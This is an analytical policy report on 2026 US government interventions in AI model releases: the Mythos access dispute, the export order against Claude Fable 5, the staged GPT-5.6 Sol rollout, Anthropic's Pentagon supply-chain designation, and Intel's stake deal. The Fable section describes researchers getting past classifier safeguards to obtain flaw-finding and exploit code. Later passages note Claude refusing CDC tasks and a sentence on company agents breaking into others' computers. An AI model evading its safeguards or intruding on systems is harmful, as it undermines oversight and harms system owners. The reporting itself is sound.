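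Less than two weeks later, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to roughly 70 more organisations, according to an unnamed administration official cited in Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The plan would have brought the total to about 120. Officials worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks as one of those concerned about capacity. Anthropic publicly denied that capacity was a constraint and said it was still discussing additional users with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

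No official publicly cited a law that would have let the White House refuse. But Anthropic had a reason to keep officials happy, because the White House was considering an executive action that might ease the dispute with the Pentagon. In the compliance condition, the potential gain from goodwill (*g*) was large.

Even so, by early June about 200 firms had access to Mythos, well above the number the White House had opposed. Officials may have changed their minds, or Anthropic may have answered their concerns about capacity, but no public account explains the expansion. At most, the objection gave the first group of defenders a few more weeks to repair their systems before others could use the model.

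### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a more powerful model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

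Three days later, on a Friday at 5.21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

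Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, the tool that BIS used against Nvidia in 2022. He did not explain his concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

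The public record does not show who took Amazon's report to the government, or whether anyone at the White House asked Lutnick to act on it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also mentions an alleged link to China, but the allegation's role in the decision is unclear.

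Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. Its safeguards use smaller AI systems called classifiers to monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately makes them block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers may therefore obtain only material that was safe anyway, and Anthropic believed this was all Amazon's method had done.

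To check, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If those results are right, Fable gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while trying to get its product back on sale, and the government had not published a technical case that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's results.

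### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes China and Russia. The other is a section of the export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. His letter went beyond those countries to cover every foreign national, and it identified no military-intelligence use. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern, but called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

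It is also doubtful that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). But Fable users receive only answers to their prompts, not the model's weights or source code, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

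The government's best reply is that a foreign rival can gain some of a model's ability through distillation, without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this.

Existing rules make that argument difficult. BIS has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Its deemed export rule also exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from it. The risk of distillation is a good reason to consider new rules for foreign access to models, rather than to interpret the existing ones as already covering it.

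Members of the House raised similar doubts in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which gave a court little time to rule. Anthropic had sent executives to Washington to negotiate. It was preparing to go public and was losing business every day its best models stayed offline, so it probably had more to gain from settling quickly than from winning in court later. Madison River had been in a similar position with the FCC.

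### How Fable came back

Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei largely stayed out of the talks, which reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

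Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body, did rate the old safeguards that highly, its assessment gave little support to the decision to take Fable off the market.

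The company also announced several commitments to the government:

- Officials will get earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests.
- Anthropic will quickly report significant ways around its safeguards, and share its fixes so that officials can test them.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
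- It will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

These extended nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so they cannot all be attributed to the order. It is also hard to tell which ones the government required. Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns, particularly about foreign users. Foreign nationals, the subject of the order, could use Fable again from 1 July.

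Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. No statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, but after this episode a developer could reasonably conclude that it would be wise to ask. On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a transparent process set out in statute.

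### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

OpenAI was the next company to need the government's agreement. On 26 June, with Fable still offline, it released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners whom the government had individually approved, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown officials the model and its launch plans, and had limited the preview "at their request".

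*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI supplied names and the government responded. The Information reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had raised the concerns behind the request, according to a summary by TechSpot (2026). No official has been publicly identified as having made the request.

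OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and did not mention any legal power to compel it. But the Fable order was keeping another developer's best model offline, so officials hardly needed to threaten OpenAI. Every AI company could see from that order that formal action was possible, which raised *p* in the compliance condition. By agreeing to the request, OpenAI accepted a short delay and reduced the risk of losing the whole launch.

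The request almost certainly changed what OpenAI did, since the company said so while objecting to the result. It argued that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

How much the request changed is less certain. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities, did not require it to hold Sol back. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete one. But OpenAI said such tests could miss dangerous uses and gave this as one reason for a phased release. It also planned two more weeks of testing by human experts. OpenAI might have started with a small group even without the request, but it would have chosen the group itself.

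CAISI evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI then launched Sol publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The administration reportedly wanted that time for intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model. This is a sensible reason for a short delay, but it does not explain how officials decided which companies got the model first. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the system an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. A security company left off the list would have had no published standard to meet and nobody to appeal to, while a competitor on the list could already be using Sol to find flaws.

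### Requests, orders and companies' own decisions

The table sets out what the public record shows about each intervention.

| Model | Who intervened | What they wanted | Power behind it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unnamed White House officials; Sacks reportedly shared the concern about capacity | No expansion to about 70 more organisations | None cited | Anthropic kept negotiating and had about 200 users by early June |
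| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lutnick | A licence for access by any foreign national | Export controls, with criminal and civil penalties | Anthropic shut down both models, then improved Fable's safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reportedly two White House offices | A first release to approved customers only | None cited, but the Fable order was two weeks old | OpenAI limited the release for 13 days |

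The order had the largest and fastest effect, as with Nvidia's chips. But the request to OpenAI worked much better than Raimondo's 2023 warning to Nvidia. OpenAI had to give up less than two weeks of general sales, while Nvidia would have had to give up a product. The threat to OpenAI was also more believable because Lutnick had just acted without warning against a model already on the market.

A developer may hold back a model for reasons other than a request from officials. OpenAI also staged access to a later model, GPT-6 Astra, but this does not by itself show that anyone in government asked it to.

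The same caution applies to the pauses in training and testing that OpenAI and Anthropic announced between July and September 2026, after incidents involving their own models. The pauses affected work inside the companies, while the interventions over Mythos, Fable and Sol concerned who could use a finished model. A developer whose agents have broken into someone else's computers has reasons to pause even without government pressure, because it has to find out what went wrong and faces lawsuits and nervous customers. Crediting the government with such a pause would require evidence that officials requested it beforehand.

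### The unpublished testing framework

Meanwhile, the administration was trying to replace these improvised requests with a regular process. Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before its wider release. Companies also influenced this process. Anthropic says it spent ten weeks working with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several other offices as they developed the approach behind the order.

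The White House finalised the framework in early August. It is voluntary and covers tests of models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The White House still had not released the text in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

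It is reasonable for the government to keep its exact test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker might learn which abilities officials worry about most. But it could safely publish who decides whether a model has passed, how long the decision may take and how a company can challenge it. Without published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats a favoured company and an unpopular one alike.

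Early access was becoming normal anyway. In July, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it. This trend makes the testers' independence more important, and that independence came into question again in November. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. White House offices had reportedly been behind the request to delay Sol. If the testers answer to the people who want a delay, a developer will struggle to tell whether a bad result reflects a dangerous model or a political decision.

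## Threats over contracts and ownership: Anthropic and Intel

While Anthropic was negotiating with the White House over Mythos, it was also suing the Defense Department. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not agree to two uses. In February 2026 the government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and every business that sold to the military. Six months earlier, President Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The executive kept his job after a meeting at the White House, and the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel.

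### What a customer can do to a supplier

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, which costs the supplier only the value of the contract. Anthropic's agreement with the Defense Department, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years. The government can do more damage by barring a company from all federal contracts, but it normally has to give the company notice and a chance to reply first.

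A supply-chain-risk designation avoids those steps. Congress created this power after warnings in 2010 that suppliers might slip malicious code into military systems. Under the law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the defense secretary can exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command troops. The law defines supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and decide in writing that no less intrusive measure would work. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

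The designation also affects the supplier's partners. If a contractor sells the military a tool for analysing satellite images and uses Claude to write the tool's reports, it has to replace Claude in that tool. The law does not require it to drop Claude from its other products, but it may do so anyway, because maintaining two versions is expensive and its managers would rather not explain to the Pentagon why they still deal with a company it has labelled a security risk.

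### The two limits

The dispute is unusually well documented because the government had to give a court its emails and internal memos. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave the company a Top Secret clearance while those terms were in force, after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the terms and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

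In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, the law may let an official collect many separate records about a person because nobody expected a machine to combine such records for millions of people at once.

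On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. After that, a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to an industry-wide policy.

### Hegseth's deadline

Hegseth met Amodei and his colleagues on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

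The two threats worked well together, even though it is hard to see how a company could be both a danger to national security and essential to it. The designation raised the loss from refusing (*L* in the compliance condition), while the threat to use the Defense Production Act suggested that Anthropic might lose its limits even if it refused.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. At 3.47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

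Agencies with no part in the dispute obeyed quickly. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", and the Federal Housing Finance Agency stopped using its products the same day. According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the formal paperwork came later, in two letters that Anthropic received on 4 March. One was under § 3252 and the other under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. The same morning, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and told him that "we are very close here".

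More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic how the orders would affect them, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. It prepared this estimate for a lawsuit, but even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. Most of the threat was therefore the damage the government might do to Anthropic's other business.

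### Control of a weapon or punishment for speech

The department's main argument was that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. Commanders need to know that a tool will work before they rely on it. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department call them if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If so, it was a poor suggestion, since an officer under attack would rarely have time to call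 a software company for permission.

The department also denied wanting either forbidden use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (WFMD). But "lawful" covers more than the department currently plans to do. Its policy on autonomous weapons is an internal directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite. A contract term mattered to both sides because it would have stayed in place after such a change.

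Anthropic complained that the government had punished it for taking a position in a negotiation and defending it publicly. It did not claim that the department had to buy Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic has much the stronger argument about the penalty, whatever one thinks of its limits on Claude's use. A customer worried about a supplier's restrictions can switch suppliers. As Judge Rita Lin wrote in March, the department "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). The government also banned Claude from a housing agency, which did nothing to protect the department's chain of command.

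The department replied that Anthropic might also interfere with Claude. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael wrote that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic gave the court evidence that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before use. The government then dropped the claim about installed models and argued instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic not to hide something in a future one. Any developer could hide something in a model that the department cannot fully inspect, so the argument depended on the government's reasons for trusting Anthropic less than other developers.

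### A win in California and a loss in Washington

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law to a federal appeals court. Microsoft and a group of retired military leaders were among the company's supporters, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). The table shows how the two cases have gone.

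| | Designation under § 3252 | Designation under § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Lin's district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| What the government had to show | A risk of covert sabotage by an adversary | A risk that Anthropic would manipulate the model, whatever its motive |

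Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Her best evidence was officials' own statements. Michael had written that the company's risk level rose partly because it became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance". The order of events also helped Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that anyone had called the company a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. The department's negotiator then kept bargaining with the company despite the allegation that it was a potential saboteur.

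The procedure was equally weak. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures would not work, but the file contained no discussion of any, and his letters to six congressional committees left out the explanation the law requires. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed him to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic its reasons and a chance to respond before acting, since the company could easily have corrected the mistake about access to installed models.

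The D.C. Circuit gave the government far more latitude. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks. The majority thought the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

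*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the court relied on past cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed them. The best-known refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude would not answer some questions.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. They concern different laws, and Katsas's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, so a company now has to guess which court's approach would apply to its own dispute. The Washington ruling is also worryingly broad. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If being able to do this is enough to make a company a supply-chain risk, the department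 could designate almost any of them, and would probably choose one that had displeased it.

Anthropic made a similar argument in October when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It said the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

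For now, the Defense Department can bar Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, but other agencies can use Anthropic's products. The Defense Department told the BBC in early October that it had stopped using them.

### Rival contracts and later meetings

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the department shared his company's objections to domestic mass surveillance and to weapons without human responsibility, and that the agreement reflected both. OpenAI nevertheless accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, and relied largely on existing law and policy and its own technical safeguards to prevent those uses. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the customer, so readers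 should discount his description somewhat. But he had identified the important difference, which is that Anthropic's wording would still have forbidden the two uses if the government changed the law or its policy, while OpenAI's might not.

The department had already chosen Google's and xAI's models for GenAI.mil, and in May it announced the agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. If officials followed Hegseth's January memo, all of those contracts allow any lawful use. Hegseth could do without Anthropic partly because its rivals were willing to sell on his terms.

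Relations with the rest of the government improved in April. Anthropic had briefed officials on Mythos before announcing it, and on 17 April Amodei met Wiles and Bessent. Around the same time, the White House budget office was preparing to let agencies use Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

The meeting probably deserves only part of the credit. Lin had blocked Trump's ban three weeks earlier, so agencies were legally free to work with Anthropic, and Mythos could find software flaws that the government badly wanted to fix. The meeting also did not end the dispute. The Pentagon went on removing Claude and defended both designations in court. In June the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market. Amodei signed Trump's AI safety accord on 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, and in November the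 government was still opposing a rehearing. Anthropic did get one lasting benefit from the Mythos talks, because Lin cited them as evidence that the government did not really believe it was dealing with a saboteur.

### Intel's ten per cent

Trump's dispute with Intel began over its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. In early August 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, wrote to Intel's board about Tan's investments in Chinese companies and about Cadence, a chip design company that Tan had run until 2021. Cadence had just agreed to plead guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. On 7 August Trump wrote that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately".

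Tan told his employees that misinformation was circulating about his past and that Intel was talking to the administration. He met Trump at the White House on 11 August, with Lutnick and Bessent. Afterwards Trump called Tan's career "an amazing story". On 22 August Intel announced that the government would become one of its largest shareholders, on these terms:

- The government would get 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion.
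- Of this, $5.7 billion would come from grants that Intel had been awarded under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 but had not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military.
- The government would have no seat on the board and would vote with the board on most matters.
- It could buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories.

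Intel's shares closed at $24.80 that day, so the government's new holding was worth about $10.7 billion, or $1.9 billion more than it was paying. The cost to Intel's other shareholders was larger than that, because the company had expected to receive the same money without issuing any shares. In return, Intel got most of the grant money sooner and with fewer conditions. The government also gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid, or to share in the profits from it.

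The legal basis was the CHIPS Act, which lets the commerce secretary give chipmakers financial assistance and make agreements on terms he considers appropriate, but does not mention buying shares. Lutnick could argue that shares are a reasonable term to ask for in exchange for public money. A critic could reply that Congress offered the grants to get factories built, and that this deal removed some of the conditions that tied the money to building them. Intel warned investors that the deal could lead to lawsuits and to trouble in foreign markets, where it made about three quarters of its sales.

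Trump said that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the United States $10 billion. His account strongly suggests that the threat mattered, although he had an obvious interest in boasting about it, and Lutnick had been interested in exchanging chip grants for shares generally. Intel's published terms did not require Tan to sell any Chinese investment. Like Nvidia's payments on its chip sales to China, agreed the same month, the deal did nothing to reduce the danger that officials had cited.

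### Why Intel settled and Anthropic did not

Trump demanded Tan's resignation but accepted shares in Intel instead, which he could present as a profit for taxpayers. Anthropic could not have satisfied Hegseth with money or shares, because he wanted a particular clause that he had just made compulsory for every AI supplier. An exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other companies to ask for one.

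Complying was also much harder for Anthropic than for Intel. Intel had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 and needed the grants, so issuing shares for them was painful but bearable. Anthropic told the department that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It had built its reputation with staff and customers on such promises, and that reputation was worth much more than the Pentagon contract. Anthropic could also sue, with a good chance of reducing its losses, and did so within two weeks.

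Michael's email of 4 March suggests that a meeting might have settled Anthropic's dispute, even if it was about principle. If the two sides really were "very close" a few days after the public break, they had found wording that both might accept, and the public fight may have made signing it too embarrassing. Lin thought the government might well have made a quiet deal once it had punished the company. Tan's dispute was also public, but he did not use it to criticise Trump's policy, and Trump could reverse himself without overruling a cabinet secretary.

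Intel's case did not involve AI safety, but it shows that what it takes to satisfy an official can be quite different from the official's stated concern. A developer in Tan's position might be asked to give up a safeguard that had nothing to do with the original complaint. Anthropic's case is direct evidence about pressure on safety limits. The company gave up most of its restrictions in ordinary bargaining before anyone threatened it. It kept the last two despite a deadline, a presidential order and a serious threat to its revenue, which shows that a well-funded developer can refuse such demands.

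It is less clear whether the refusal made anyone safer. The Pentagon can now use a competitor's model for any lawful purpose that Claude's terms forbade. Anthropic's limits would have restrained the military only if several suppliers had insisted on them, or if Claude had been too good to replace. The episode probably made other suppliers less likely to insist on such limits. In briefs supporting Anthropic, trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In another, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about how people could misuse the technology.

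## Who gets access, and what it has achieved for AI safety

Lip-Bu Tan visited the White House four days after President Trump demanded his resignation, and Dario Amodei met the chief of staff while his company was suing the Defense Department. Most people who want to change AI policy never get such a meeting. Researchers have measured, mainly in Congress, which people get access to officials and what those people gain from it.

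### Donors and members of Congress

It is hard to tell whether donations lead to meetings, because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them and might have met them anyway. Kalla and Broockman (2016) avoided this problem in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, which they describe as the first randomised field experiment on the subject.

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It approached 191 House members from one party, all but one of those in the party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district the group found about a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns, then emailed the representative's office to ask for a half-hour meeting.

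The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records, ideology and length of service. In each group, they randomly chose one office to receive an email that described the visitors as "active political donors". The other two received the same email, except that it described the visitors as "concerned constituents". All the visitors were donors, and no email included the amounts or recipients of their donations.

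| Most senior person the visitors met | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Anyone down to legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether an office agreed to a meeting, but a large effect on who attended. The gap in chief-of-staff attendance is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its exact size is uncertain because the percentages represent eight offices in one group and three in the other.

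The experiment provides very little evidence about whether the meetings changed policy. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study. The proportion was the same in both groups, and several of the nine had never answered the request for a meeting.

In another experiment, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that officials treated donors better. The two results are compatible because the law requires officials to answer records requests but not to meet campaigners, so they have more room for favouritism when granting meetings. Officials are likewise free to refuse almost all informal engagement.

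### What clients and investors pay for

Many lobbyists used to work for politicians. Clients might hire them for their contacts or for their knowledge of how government works, and a lobbyist's fees alone do not show which. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the two by looking at what happened when a lobbyist's former boss left Congress. In simplified form, they estimated:

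log *R* = *a* + *βP* + other factors

*R* is the revenue from a lobbyist's contracts in a half-year, and *P* is the number of serving politicians the lobbyist once worked for. *a* differs for each lobbyist and captures lasting qualities such as skill. When a senator retires or loses an election, *P* falls for the senator's former staff but their skill doesn't change, so *β* measures the connection's effect on revenue.

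Eighty-eight lobbyists lost a connection to a senator between 1998 and 2008. Their revenue fell by an average of 24 per cent relative to similar lobbyists whose connections had not changed. The fall came within six months and lasted. It was about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist, but this overstates one person's share because Blanes i Vidal and colleagues credited everyone on a contract with its full value. Lobbyists lost most when the politician had sat on a powerful committee, such as the one that controls federal spending, and the researchers detected no fall when the politician had not.

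Clients evidently valued access to a particular person in office, but they may have been wrong about what it achieved. The study measured their payments, not the laws that followed.

In *All the president's friends*, Brown and Huang (2020) searched the Obama White House's visitor logs for executives of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. They found 2,401 meetings with senior officials from 2009 to 2015. In a typical year, executives from about 11 per cent of the companies visited. These were mostly large companies, and those that had given more to Obama's campaigns were more likely to get access.

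From the day before a meeting to ten days after it, a company's shares rose about 0.38 per cent more than expected from the market's movements. For a company worth $50 billion, that would be $190 million. The gain was 0.51 per cent for companies whose donations had favoured Obama and 0.27 per cent for the others.

An executive might visit the White House because good news is already on the way, so the meeting may not have caused the rise. The 2016 election offers a partial check, because Trump's victory surprised most investors and suddenly made contacts in the Obama administration less useful. Over the next three days, shares in companies with those contacts did about 0.70 per cent worse than shares in similar companies without them. Brown and Huang also found that companies received more government contracts and more favourable treatment from regulators after their meetings.

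Researchers could not easily repeat this work for Trump's first term because he closed the visitor logs to the public in April 2017, as FA Magazine reported.

### What changes at the White House

Officials have too little time, so someone has to ration it. A scheduler does this in a House office, and largely the chief of staff does it in the White House. Connections probably last no longer in the executive branch than in the Senate, because a president can dismiss most of his appointees at any time.

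But a single conversation with a president can achieve much more than one with a House member. A House member has one vote in 435, so persuading her rarely changes policy. Trump reversed a decision on chip exports within days of seeing Jensen Huang, without needing anyone else's vote. What a president grants is also easier to lose, since the next visitor can ask him to change his mind again. And a campaigner who can't reach the president has no equivalent official to try, whereas one turned away by a House office can try hundreds of others.

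Unlike CREDO's volunteers, several heads of AI companies already know Trump, and he takes their calls.

None of the four studies measured a benefit to the public. The companies in Brown and Huang's study gained contracts and lighter regulation, which help the company that asks for them. Making AI safer usually requires somebody to spend money or delay a product, and asking for it often annoys other companies that have their own access to officials.

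### President Biden's order of October 2023

Advisers and outside experts once used their access to secure a binding safety rule. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI that required developers to tell the government about their most powerful models.

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, led the work, and Ben Buchanan, an academic who had joined the White House, advised on AI. In June 2023 Biden met a group of researchers and campaigners in San Francisco, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology.

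Experts at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Defense Department, apparently had a more direct effect on the order's text. Politico reported in December 2023 that they had helped with the order and that its reporting rules closely resembled their recommendations. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House until 2022. Lobbyists' clients pay for that kind of connection, but Matheny was offering technical advice and did not represent a company.

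RAND had also received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics objected that a wealthy donor's priorities had influenced the order. Supporters could reply that officials writing technical rules need expert help, and that the White House was free to ignore the advice.

The reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act and applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. A developer had to report its plans to train such a model, how it protected the weights from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

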